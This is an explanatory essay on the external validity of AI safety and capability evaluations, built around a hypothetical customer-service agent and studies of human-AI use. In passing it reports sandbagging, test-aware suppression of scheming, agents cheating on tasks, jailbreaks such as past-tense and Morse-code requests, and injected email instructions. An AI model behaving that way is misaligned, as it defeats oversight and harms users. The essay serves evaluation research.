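# Whether AI safety and capability tests hold in deployment when users, tools and other agents intervene

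## What a pre-deployment test is meant to tell us

An AI evaluation is a planned test of an AI model, or of a larger system that contains one, run to support a claim about what the model can do or how it will behave. Most of these models are large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text to produce text of their own. When developers connect them to other software, they can also act, for example by searching a database, sending an email or paying out a refund. Developers call a model that acts over many steps with little supervision an agent.

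One kind of evaluation is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that can be reused across models. Another is red-teaming, in which people or automated attackers look for inputs that make a model fail and adapt their attacks as they go. Developers do much of this testing themselves before release, and outsiders do some of it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names the nonprofit METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators of its Claude models. Outsiders can also assess a developer's tests. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot in which the research lab's staff will work inside OpenAI to see how well the company's own tests capture behaviours such as deception.

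According to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), test results inform decisions about whether a model is ready to deploy, which safeguards ship with it, and what the next round of safety training should work on. Companies also tie decisions to test results in advance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the field by more than 100 experts, counted 12 companies that published or updated a "Frontier AI Safety Framework" in 2025 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). These frameworks typically set levels of risk or dangerous ability and state what the company will do if a model reaches them. Meta's framework, in the version reviewed for the report, rules out release at "high" risk and stops development at "critical". The South Korean company Naver may instead open a risky system to authorised users only. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* also treats use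 inside the company as a deployment in its own right, with alignment tests and close monitoring.

### Capability, propensity and safeguards

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do when testers make it try. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), on a model for writing and reasoning about code, includes a typical example, a virology test on which human experts score 22% and the open model gpt-oss-120b scored about 41%. The report places Meta's own model near the experts and behind the best open models. Such a test observes only performance, which *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) separates from competence, the possession of the ability. The distinction matters most when a score is low, because the model may lack the ability or the testers may not have found the way to bring it out, a process called elicitation.

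A propensity evaluation measures what a model tends to do when it has a choice. The security company Gray Swan, for example, gives agents ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and counts the runs in which they cheat to finish. Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 8.0% on this test in the company's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*.

Safeguard tests measure how well protections, including the model's trained refusals and any filters around it, hold when someone wants harmful help. Gray Swan reports the chance that a single jailbreak attempt (an input designed to get round the restrictions) succeeds. For Gemini 4 Neon and chemical weapons, the figure is 5.7%. SecureBio's BioTIER benchmark uses 542 biology prompts to measure how many hazardous prompts a model refuses and how many benign ones it answers. Both measures are needed because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on the hazardous prompts.

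In practice the categories overlap. Anthropic's "safety evaluations" are propensity tests, but they include cases where a user openly asks for something harmful, which belong to safeguard testing. Tests can also confuse propensity with capability. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) criticises propensity tests whose situations vary in difficulty. An agent that never cheats in such a test may just have failed to find a way to cheat. Evaluators still need to measure both. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), an agenda from an international meeting of researchers, capability tests show what harm a system could do, but estimating how likely that harm is requires knowing the system's propensity to use those capabilities.

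### Four claims that a test may support

We can judge whether a test score is good evidence only once someone has said what they want to conclude from it. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) describes validity as a property of a proposed interpretation and use of a result, rather than of a benchmark in isolation.

Suppose an online shop wants an agent to handle its customer service. The agent can look up orders, explain the returns policy and grant refunds. Before launch the shop tests it alone, in 1,000 scripted conversations with a dummy copy of the order database, and in 20 of them the agent grants a refund that the policy forbids. (The shop and all its figures are invented.)

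The shop might conclude that about 2% of real conversations will end in a wrong refund. This claim about how often a failure will occur requires test conversations that resemble real ones in both content and proportions. Suppose 900 of the scripted conversations were simple questions, with 9 wrong refunds, and 100 were disputes, with 11. If disputes make up 40% of real traffic, the expected rate is 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 11% = 5%, even though the agent behaves exactly as it did in the test. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* raises the same objection to single propensity scores, which change with the benchmark's mix of situations.

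Next year the shop has a new version and wants to know whether it is better or worse than the old one. Here the absolute rate can be off, provided that both versions took the same test under the same conditions and that the ranking would survive in real use. The first condition is easy to break. Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) reports that trivial formatting changes, such as relabelling the options from (A) to (1), moved accuracy on a popular multiple-choice benchmark by about 5%. As for the ranking, an unchanged average can hide concentrated deterioration, as *When benchmark inferences do not compose* warns. In the shop's case it might look like this:

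| | Wrong refunds, simple questions | Wrong refunds, disputes | Overall in the test (10% disputes) | Overall in real use (40% disputes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 1% | 11% | 2% | 5% |
| New version | 0% | 20% | 2% | 8% |

The test shows a tie, and the new version is clearly worse for the customers the shop actually has.

Another kind of claim sets a ceiling on an ability. The shop might want to claim that its agent lacks the skill to break into the payment system. Developers make the same kind of claim about weapons or cyberattacks, sometimes inside a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives a strong example, that a system is "not capable of causing serious harm" however anyone modifies or uses it. One success proves that an ability exists, but failures prove a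 ceiling only if the testers tried at least as hard to draw out the ability as anyone will later. The same paper also describes a more modest argument, which requires evidence about controls because it accepts that the system has the dangerous ability and relies on the controls to keep it from being used.

*The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) states that a test can set a ceiling on a dangerous property in deployment only if it brings out at least as much of that property as real use does. In the paper's hypothetical example, a model schemes (acts covertly against its developers' wishes) in 5% of test runs, and the developer claims that the rate in deployment is at most 10%. If test conditions suppress scheming by 20 percentage points, the rate in deployment is 25%. Such suppression could arise from evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is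 in a test, which *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) describes as widely observed.

The hardest claim to support is that a behaviour is absent. Suppose the shop's agent never gave one customer's address to another in the 1,000 scripted conversations. At 95% confidence, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, since (1 − 0.003)^1000 is roughly 0.05. At 100,000 conversations a month, that rate would mean about 300 leaks. Even this bound assumes that real conversations are like the scripted ones.

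A zero can also come from a broken measurement. Some of Anthropic's models once scored exactly 0 for bias on a test of social stereotypes because they were not answering the questions. Staff took the score for progress until a colleague asked whether the models were answering at all. A test can also find nothing because nobody tried the inputs that trigger the behaviour. *The Singapore Consensus* mentions a system that consistently gave bomb-making instructions to people who asked in Morse code, which researchers discovered only after its release, and concludes that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour.

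One response is to shift the burden of proof. Anthropic's *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* commits the company to showing that a model lacks certain dangerous capabilities or, failing that, to acting as if it has them. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers did something similar in 2025, applying stronger safeguards as a precaution when they could not rule out that new models had crossed a capability threshold. That seems the sensible way to use an inconclusive test, although it doesn't show whether the safeguards work.

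### What changes after the test

The shop tested one configuration, meaning a specific combination of model, instructions, tools, permissions and scaffold. The scaffold is the software around a model that splits up tasks, calls tools or passes outputs back to the model. The deployment context is everything around the model in use, including the people and the stakes. Vishwarupe and colleagues borrow the formula B = f(M, S, C), in which behaviour is a function of model, scaffold and context. A test tries to hold all three fixed.

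An intervention is an action by a user, developer, tool or other agent that makes the system or its context differ from what the testers examined. At launch, the shop connects its agent to the live order and payment systems, opens it to real customers, and has it arrange replacements with a supplier's agent. The results could now change in four ways.

- **The user.** The scripted customers asked once and accepted the answer. A real customer who gets a refusal rephrases the request, invents a sick child, or comes back an hour later. The 2% figure says little about people who push.
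- **Tools and scaffold.** The dummy database always replied. The live payment system times out, the scaffold tries again, and the customer gets two refunds. An incoming email might also contain text that the agent mistakes for an instruction from the shop.
- **Later changes to the model.** The shop retrains the agent to sound friendlier, or the company that supplies the model updates it. The old results then describe a model that is no longer in use.
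- **Other agents.** The supplier's agent writes that the shop has already agreed to pay for a faulty batch, and the shop's agent takes its word for it. No test conversation included another agent, so the shop has no failure rate for this at all, good or bad.

Some interventions help. If the live payment system rejects every refund above a fixed sum, it will block mistakes that nothing stopped in the test. Whether an intervention makes results better or worse than in the test has to be checked case by case.

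These changes can continue after launch. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a survey of ways AI could cause catastrophe, notes that a deployment may gain new tools or responsibilities after its first evaluation, which leaves the earlier findings incomplete. A model's refusals can also change after release. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) tracks released models, and one Anthropic model's score for answering benign biology prompts jumped from about 37% to 57% in early November 2026. The change may well have helped biologists, but a reader of the model's launch documents would not know about it.

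The company that built and tested the model often has little control over how it is deployed. In the companion report to the 2026 edition of the Singapore Consensus, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) write that responsibility for agents is spread across developers, deployers, cloud platforms and open-source projects, and conclude that none of them can ensure an agent's reliability alone.

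### The evaluation gap

External validity is the degree to which a test's conclusion holds outside the test's conditions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that performance on pre-deployment tests does not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the real world. It calls this shortfall an "evaluation gap" and attributes it to three limitations of current testing.

Many benchmarks fail to measure the ability they are supposed to measure. A model can often answer multiple-choice questions correctly by using a shortcut, which inflates its score. In some experiments, models have instead underperformed during evaluation, which is known as sandbagging. Because scores can be too high or too low, a deployer cannot correct them by subtracting a standard amount from each. This problem would exist even if nothing changed after the test.

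The report also finds that benchmark performance alone is a poor guide to behaviour in use. It cites a study that resembles the example of the shop's friendlier agent, in which researchers fine-tuned (further trained) language models to sound warm or empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. A medical study found that models with strong benchmark results still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous responses across more than 300,000 real interactions. The warmth study is more relevant here because it isolates a single change that a product team might make for commercial reasons and that barely affected benchmark scores.

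Finally, testers cannot anticipate every way a system will fail, because its possible uses are too many and varied. Rephrasing a harmful request in the past tense has been enough to get round safety training. Red-teaming helps because, unlike a benchmark, it lets attackers improvise, but its results depend on the team's members, their instructions, the number of rounds and the tools the model can reach. The report therefore warns against treating a failure to find risks as evidence that the risks are low. If the shop's red team tested the agent for a week without access to the live payment system and found no problems, that result would not cover the double refund or the supplier's agent.

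## When a test result carries over to a changed context

In the shop's test, 2% of conversations ended in a wrong refund, and a larger share of disputes turned that into 5% in real use. The calculation follows a general rule. If we sort everything a system will face into contexts, such as simple questions and disputes, its overall failure rate R is a sum over them:

R = Σ p(c) × r(c, s)

Here p(c) is the share of use in context c, and r(c, s) is the failure rate in that context with the system in configuration s. A test measures R for one mix of contexts and one configuration.

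### Three effects of an intervention

An intervention can change the mix of contexts. Suppose the shop sorts requests by how clear they are, and its agent fails on 1% of clear requests and 10% of ambiguous ones. If 90% of the test requests are clear, the failure rate in the test is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9%. Real customers write carelessly, and half of their requests are ambiguous, so the failure rate in use is 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 10% = 5.5%. If the shop knows the new mix, it can predict this rate without a new test by reweighting, which means applying the new proportions to the measured failure rates.

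An intervention can also change the failure rate within a context. Suppose the shop adds a tool that guesses which order an ambiguous request refers to, and its bad guesses raise the failure rate on ambiguous requests to 20%. The true rate is now 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 20% = 10.5%, while reweighting the old results still gives 5.5%. Better data about customers would not correct this error, so the shop has to test the agent with the tool attached. It also has to choose the test requests carefully, because on the old 90/10 mix the tool raises the failure rate only from 1.9% to 2.9%. A team could easily accept that one-point increase in the test without realizing that the increase in use would be five points.

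Looking up the rates in the shop's logs instead of running the new test is risky, because nobody assigned configurations to requests at random. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a router, which is software that sends each query to one of several models. If the router sends the harder queries to the larger model, that model may wrongly look worse in the logs. More logs of the same kind would make the estimates more precise without correcting this error.

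Finally, the contexts a system meets can depend on its own earlier outputs. If the agent pays out on vague complaints, customers may learn to complain vaguely. The mix of contexts p(c) then depends on the configuration s, and the shop cannot observe the new mix until it has deployed the new agent.

### The transport formula

Transport means applying a measured result to a different setting under stated assumptions that justify doing so. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, complain that the older literature mostly lists "threats", or things that may go wrong when we apply a study elsewhere, and rarely states the "licensing assumptions" that would make the transfer correct. They suspect researchers prefer to cite threats because doing so looks prudent, while stating an assumption explicitly invites criticism.

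Their opening example is a trial in Los Angeles that measures the effect of a treatment in each age group. We want the effect in New York, where people are older on average. The transport formula is

P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) × P\*(z)

where x is the treatment, y the outcome and z the age group, and the sum runs over age groups. The asterisk marks New York, and do(x) means that experimenters set the treatment instead of letting people choose it. This is reweighting again. For an AI test, the treatment is running a particular configuration, and the context takes the place of age.

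The formula is correct only if people of the same age respond alike in both cities. Pearl and Bareinboim show such assumptions in a "selection diagram", which has arrows from causes to effects and an extra arrow into every variable whose mechanism might differ between the settings. Leaving out the extra arrow into the outcome means assuming that the city makes no difference to the outcome once we know a person's age. The shop's new tool changes how failures arise on ambiguous requests, so its diagram needs that arrow and the formula no longer applies. If every variable needs an extra arrow, we can learn nothing about the new setting from the study.

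The assumption can hold for the real cause but fail for the variable the testers recorded. Pearl and Bareinboim replace age with language proficiency, which has no effect of its own but correlates with age, and they suppose that nobody recorded age. Proficiency differs between the cities. The Los Angeles result needs adjusting if this is because New Yorkers are older, but it applies without adjustment if the ages are the same and New Yorkers acquire the skills earlier. Testers cannot tell which explanation is true from data on proficiency alone.

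The same thing could happen to the shop if it had recorded the length of each message instead of its clarity. Suppose half of the test messages were short, including all the ambiguous ones, and the agent failed on 2.8% of short messages and 1% of long ones. The shop then launches a phone app on which every message is short, and reweighting by length predicts a failure rate of 2.8%. The shop can't tell whether that prediction is right without knowing why the messages got shorter. If a tenth of the app's requests are ambiguous, as in the test, the true rate is still 1.9%, and if half are ambiguous, it is 5.5%.

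Results need different weights when they are sorted by a variable that the system itself influences. In Pearl and Bareinboim's medical version, z is a biological marker that the drug changes and that in turn affects the disease. The correct weights are the marker levels that the drug produces in the new population, P\*(z | do(x)), not the levels found there beforehand. The number of turns in a conversation is also such a variable, because an unhelpful reply makes the customer write again. If the shop sorts its results by number of turns, it should not weight them by the turn counts of the agent it is replacing.

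### Overlap between test and use

Reweighting also requires overlap, which means that every context in deployment must have appeared in the test. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) scores models against a "deployment profile" and assumes that the profile contains no context with zero probability in the test. It also assumes that only the mix of contexts changes, while outcomes within each context stay the same.

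Even when a test includes every kind of request found in deployment, its prediction is imprecise if it has few examples of a common kind. If only 10 of the shop's 1,000 test requests had been ambiguous, compared with half of its real requests, each of those 10 would count 50 times as much in the prediction as in the test. One more or one fewer failure among them would change the predicted failure rate by 5 percentage points.

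With no overlap, the shop can only give a range for the failure rate. Suppose 5% of its traffic will come from suppliers' agents, which the test did not include, and the shop's agent fails on the other 95% at the tested rate of 1.9%. The overall rate could be anything from 1.8%, if the shop's agent never fails with suppliers' agents, to 6.8%, if it always does.

Overlap is especially hard to get when the data are written responses. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) tried to rank five language model configurations by reweighting responses logged from just one of them. After they stabilised the weights, a standard diagnostic showed no problem, yet the method ordered only 47% of pairs correctly, which is about chance. It failed because their estimates of how likely each model was to write a given response were unreliable and because overlap was low. For the three configurations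 that really differed from the logged one, only 19% to 49% of the logged responses fell in the range typical of the new configuration. When they scored fresh responses from each configuration instead, they ordered 94% of pairs correctly.

### When the system changes its own inputs

Research on performative prediction examines how a model's predictions affect its own data. Perdomo and colleagues founded the field in 2020, and *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) surveys it. A prediction can make itself more accurate or less accurate. When a platform recommends a video that it predicts users will click on, the prominent display brings the video more clicks. A forecast of light traffic on a road draws drivers to it, which makes the traffic heavier than predicted.

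The central idea is a "distribution map", D(θ), which gives the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. Standard machine learning treats that distribution as fixed. If it isn't, the expected loss of a new model after deployment has two parts:

risk after deployment = risk on current data + change in risk from the data shift that the model causes

Suppose half of the shop's current requests are ambiguous, and a new agent has the usual failure rates of 1% on clear requests and 10% on ambiguous ones. It would fail on 5.5% of all current requests. But the new agent is more generous with vague complaints, customers notice, and the ambiguous share rises to 70%. The failure rate becomes 0.3 × 1% + 0.7 × 10% = 7.3%. The shop could have estimated the 5.5% from its existing data before launch, but to predict the other 1.8 points it would also need a theory of how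 customers respond, or a trial release.

Feedback can also lower the failure rate. An agent that always asks for an order number may teach customers to include one, and if the ambiguous share falls to 20%, the rate drops to 2.8%. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this "steering", as opposed to learning to do better on existing data. Steering isn't always good for users, because an agent that makes disputes so tiresome that customers give up will also record fewer failures.

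Developers usually respond to shifting data by retraining. Let ε measure how far the data move when the model's parameters change, β how strongly the gradient of the loss reacts to a change in the data, and γ how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges if ε < γ/β, because each round multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. If that ratio is one half, five rounds shrink the distance to at most about 3% of its original size. The proof requires a strongly convex, or bowl-shaped, loss, which large neural networks do not have. For language models, it therefore explains how retraining can converge but does not guarantee that it will. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) describes a stability result that does not restrict how the data respond, for a developer who draws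 each model at random from a mixture. It also points out that deploying a new model often costs far more than collecting data, which limits the number of retraining rounds.

A stable model is the best model for the data it brings about, but it may not be a good one. A different model might bring about different data and do much better on it. If the shop keeps testing its agent on recent traffic and finds nothing left to improve, the reason may be that customers have adapted to the agent's faults.

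### What zero failures can show

The examples so far treat the rates in the sum as known, but testers have to estimate them from a limited number of trials. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, sets out three conditions for inferring behaviour in deployment from a safety test:

- **Statistical sufficiency.** The test has enough trials to distinguish a real difference from chance.
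- **Distributional validity.** The test inputs represent the inputs in deployment.
- **Structural generalization.** Good results extend beyond the particular prompts in the test, so that a pass reflects a real safety property and not a learned response to familiar wording.

Each condition prevents a different error in the sum. With too few trials, the estimate of r(c, s) is imprecise. If the test inputs are unrepresentative, p(c) is wrong. If the model has learned only to refuse certain phrasings, r(c, s) will be higher on other requests of the same kind than on the tested ones.

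The statistics are simplest when a test finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three. For the shop's 1,000 conversations without a leaked address, the bound is the 0.3% already mentioned. For a test with no failures on the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, it is 0.57%.

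Tests of this size can easily miss rare harms. Kaur calculates that a model with a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 would get through AdvBench without a single harmful answer 59% of the time. Getting that chance below 5% takes 2,995 prompts, but the largest of the eight test suites in the paper has 2,100. For a harm rate of 1 in 10,000, it takes 29,956. Kaur doesn't consider such benchmarks worthless, though. For a harm rate of 1 in 100, 299 prompts are enough, and seven of the eight suites have at least that many. The sensible response is to publish the bound and look for other kinds of evidence on rare and catastrophic harms.

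The number of trials is often overstated because test writers produce many prompts by rewording a few templates. If each template yields m prompts whose results have correlation ρ, a common approximation for the effective number of trials is n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ). With 10 prompts per template and a correlation of only 0.1, 1,000 prompts carry about as much information as 526 independent ones, and the bound nearly doubles. Kaur applies the same logic to human attackers, counting an expert who sends 100 messages, each adapted to the last reply, as one trial.

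A single trial can provide strong evidence about whether a model has a dangerous flaw. Suppose an expert's attack succeeds against 90% of models that have the flaw and 10% of those that don't. If the attack fails, the odds that the model has the flaw fall by a factor of nine. If an attack succeeds equally often against both kinds of model, its failure gives no information about the flaw. Testers therefore need to try their attack on a model known to have the flaw, but Kaur finds that almost no laboratory reports the result of such a check.

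These bounds apply only to the distribution that the testers sampled. If the shop's 1,000 test requests, 900 clear and 100 ambiguous, had produced no failures, the bound for that mix would be 0.3%. But that result would also be compatible with an agent that never fails on clear requests and fails on 3% of ambiguous ones, since the test included only 100 of them. If half of real requests are ambiguous, the bound rises to 1.5%, because ambiguous requests are five times as common in use as in the test. The test provides no bound for contexts it didn't include.

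Kaur also measured how much benchmark prompts differ from ordinary use by comparing the benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries. On a word-based similarity scale, the benchmark prompts scored 0.18 against each other and 0.057 against the real queries. They could still be good tests of misuse, since attackers don't write like ordinary users either. Nobody has published a large collection of real attacks to compare the benchmarks with, and Kaur thinks building one matters more than enlarging the benchmarks.

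### Testing whether a result transports

Landesberg and Narayan's main contribution is a way to check a transport assumption with data. They study LLM judges, language models that score other models' answers in place of people. A judge's score is a cheap surrogate for what developers care about, as cholesterol is for heart disease, and the relation between the score and that outcome can change when the system changes.

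They collected 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people chat with anonymous models, and had five configurations answer all of them. A small model, GPT-4.1 nano, was the cheap judge. GPT-5, at about 16 times the price, supplied the scores that they treated as correct. Using answers from a base configuration (Llama 3.3 70B with a standard prompt), they fitted a function f that predicts the expensive score Y from the cheap score S and features X such as the length of the answer. They then asked whether the prediction stayed right on average for each of the other configurations, that is, whether

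E[Y − f(S, X)] = 0

The cheap judge's calibration carried over to a copy of the base configuration, the same model with a modified prompt, and a larger model. It failed for an adversarial configuration instructed to give confusing, low-quality answers, where the calibrated judge overestimated quality by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. All the configurations answered the same prompts, so comparing test inputs with real inputs could not have revealed the problem. The differences were in the answers and in how the judge scored them.

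The judge still ranked the adversarial configuration correctly, even though it got the score badly wrong. After correction, that configuration scored about 0.48, well below the others at around 0.75, so a developer who wanted only to pick the best configuration would have made the same choice from the uncorrected scores. But in a separate experiment on writing code, GPT-4o mini overrated its own answers by 0.065, which could easily reverse a close comparison.

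The check is affordable, with 50 to 200 expensive labels recommended for each new configuration, time period or group of users. But it only tests an average, so a judge that scores one group too high and another too low could still pass. It also doesn't help with rare harms, since 100 labels without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to 3%. And because GPT-5 supplied the answers treated as correct in this experiment, a pass means agreement with GPT-5, which may not match what users think.

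### When nobody can specify the distribution

Everything above assumes that someone can list the contexts and estimate how common they are, which looks impossible for a general-purpose chatbot. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) points out that what users type next depends on their own choices, the model's replies, the interface and the surrounding workflow. We can always write down a probability distribution over conversations, but that gives us no reason to expect future conversations to follow it. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws on policing, goes further and concludes that an organisation deploying general-purpose AI has no pre-deployment evidence to consult, and that each deployment must generate its own.

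The objection is right about overall failure rates in open-ended use, but tests before release can still support conclusions that don't depend on the mix. One success proves an ability under the tested conditions, as Vishwarupe and colleagues note, however rare those conditions turn out to be. Bounds on the worst context don't depend on the mix either. If the shop's agent fails on 1% of clear requests and 10% of ambiguous ones, its overall failure rate can't exceed 10% whatever the mix, provided the configuration stays the same and the two groups cover every request.

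Mukundan and colleagues propose narrowing the claim. In a bounded workflow, testers may be able to make a defensible estimate of the distribution. Elsewhere, they can examine a range of plausible scenarios and claim less. Mukundan and colleagues want regulators to require explicit boundaries covering tasks, populations, languages, interfaces, tools and model versions. Automated driving already sets such boundaries. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) describes its "operational design domains", which specify the places, weather, roads and traffic for which a system's results hold. Anyone who wants to extend the results to other conditions, such as snow, has to supply evidence about those conditions.

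For the shop, a scoped claim might cover one version of the agent, with the order database but without the guessing tool, answering written requests in English from logged-in customers. The shop can enforce most of these limits in software, which supports the claim better than any statistical adjustment. When someone adds the guessing tool, the old result clearly no longer applies.

Narrow claims are hard to combine, though. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* argues that two well-supported results need not support the conclusion that seems to follow from both. One study might show that a model answers legal questions accurately when it has the relevant text, and another that lawyers catch most errors in a different product's memos. Even with both results, a law firm could not tell how many errors will reach its clients. Vendors of legal research tools made a similar inference when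 they advertised their products as free of hallucinations (invented information) because the tools retrieved real documents. A later evaluation found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

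## What changes when people use the model

Most capability tests give the model a complete question and score its reply. In ordinary use, a person decides what to ask and what to do with the reply. Suppose a woman with a sudden, violent headache consults a chatbot. She might ask only whether stress could be the cause, which narrows the answer. She might leave out that the pain came on within seconds, because she doesn't know that this matters. The chatbot could draw this out with a follow-up question, or she could add it later. She then has to judge the reply, which may list several possible causes, and decide whether to go to hospital.

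A simple formula captures most of this. Let a be the chance that the model gives the right answer at some point in the conversation, u the chance that the user adopts a right answer when there is one, and v the chance that the user gets to the right result when there isn't. Then

P(right outcome) = a × u + (1 − a) × v

A test of the model alone measures how often it answers well-written questions correctly. Using that score to predict how users will do assumes that they accept every correct answer and never catch a wrong one. Users can do worse than the test predicts if they give the model less information or ignore its good answers. They can also do better if they prompt the model more skilfully than the testers did or catch its mistakes.

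### The same questions with and without a person

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) found both effects. The researchers took 396 questions on mathematics, physics and moral judgement from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark, and collected answers to each from a model alone, from people alone, and from people who had to consult the model. They tested GPT-4o and a much smaller model, Llama-3.1-8b. The main study had 650 online workers, who earned ten cents extra for each correct answer and could use the chatbot however they liked.

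Tested on its own, GPT-4o beat the small model by 25 percentage points. When people used the models, the gap was 9 points if they went straight to the chatbot and 5 points if they tried the question themselves first. GPT-4o stayed ahead, but the size of the gap would matter to a company deciding whether the larger model is worth its price.

The gap shrank because users affected the two models differently. With GPT-4o, people scored lower than the model alone on 57% of questions and higher on 15%. With the small model, they scored lower on 39% and higher on 44%, since it made more mistakes for them to correct.

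Most of GPT-4o's losses came from the conversation itself and not from users rejecting good answers. Chang and colleagues looked at more than 300 conversations that ended in a wrong answer to a question GPT-4o always got right alone. The model had given the right answer in only 36% of them. Users had often asked a related but different question, for instance by leaving out information that a maths problem needed. Only 34% of all conversations went the way a benchmark assumes, with the user passing on the question nearly word for word, the model answering and the user submitting that answer. (GPT-4o did the classifying, so these shares are approximate.)

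The benchmark's format also mattered. When the model had to answer with a single letter, as many leaderboards require, its accuracy and its users' accuracy differed by 21 points on average. Letting it answer in free text cut the difference to 10 points. That change is easy to make, but free-text scores were still a poor predictor of which questions users would get right, with a correlation of about 0.45. If users and the model alone had been equally accurate on each question, the correlation would have been about 0.9.

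People in this study benefited from the chatbot. Those who answered first on their own and then with its help corrected 54% of their wrong answers and changed 10% of their right answers to wrong ones.

### Medical decisions

In a randomized trial of medical advice, people got no such benefit. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, assigned 1,298 UK adults to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which was mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Participants read scenarios written by doctors, chose a course of action on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance, and named the conditions they had in mind.

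Given the full text of the scenarios, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%. The control group chose the right course of action about as often as the people using the models, and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

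Information was lost both when the models made suggestions and when users chose among them. In conversation, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of cases, compared with 94.9% when they were given the full text. Users then named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, so at most about half of those who received a good suggestion adopted it. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and only 34% of these were correct, so users had little to guide them. The conditions that users finally listed were correct 38.7% of the time, only slightly better than picking from the model's suggestions at random.

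Bean and colleagues also read 30 of the transcripts. In 16, the user's first message gave only part of the relevant information, and in 7 of those the user supplied more later. The models also made mistakes. When two users described the symptoms of the same kind of brain haemorrhage in very similar words, the chatbot told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

Standard tests would not have revealed the problem. Models sometimes scored above 80% on medical licensing exam questions about the same conditions on which their users scored below 20%. Simulated users (language models playing patients) also did better than the real participants.

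The participants were imagining their symptoms, and frightened patients might be more or less careful than they were. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at questioning a patient as a doctor would, which would address the first loss. Finding out requires repeating the trial with newer models, because a higher exam score would not show that they question patients better.

### Two biology studies that seem to disagree

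An uplift trial compares people who have an AI model with people who do not. Developers and governments use such trials to judge whether a model would help someone cause serious harm, and biology is a main concern. Two trials compared novices who had language models and the internet with novices who had only the internet. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) found no significant gain from the models in a physical laboratory, while *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a large gain on tasks done on a computer.

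| | Hong and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Practical laboratory work | Written, multiple-choice and coding problems |
| Participants | 153 novices, mostly undergraduates | 10 novices from non-technical fields and 47 with technical backgrounds |
| Time | 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks | Up to 13 hours for the longest tasks |
| Models | Mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI | Models from the same companies and period |
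| With models | 5.2% completed the core tasks | About 17% accuracy |
| Without models | 6.6% completed the core tasks | About 5% accuracy |

The laboratory result does not show that the models were useless, because only nine people in the whole trial completed the core tasks. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut success by three quarters or more than doubled it. In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that access to a model multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the group with models reached the step. A modest benefit seems most likely.

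There are also reasons to discount the computer study's results somewhat. It reports that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, and the ratio of accuracies is about 3.4. Novices with models beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores, but the experts had no models and only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The ten non-technical participants alternated between the two conditions in a fixed order, not a random one.

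The results still differ after these adjustments, probably mainly because the types of task differ. A model's output can serve directly as the answer on a written test, but in a laboratory someone has to carry out the instructions by hand and notice when something looks wrong. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which makes sense if they mainly needed to see how things are done.

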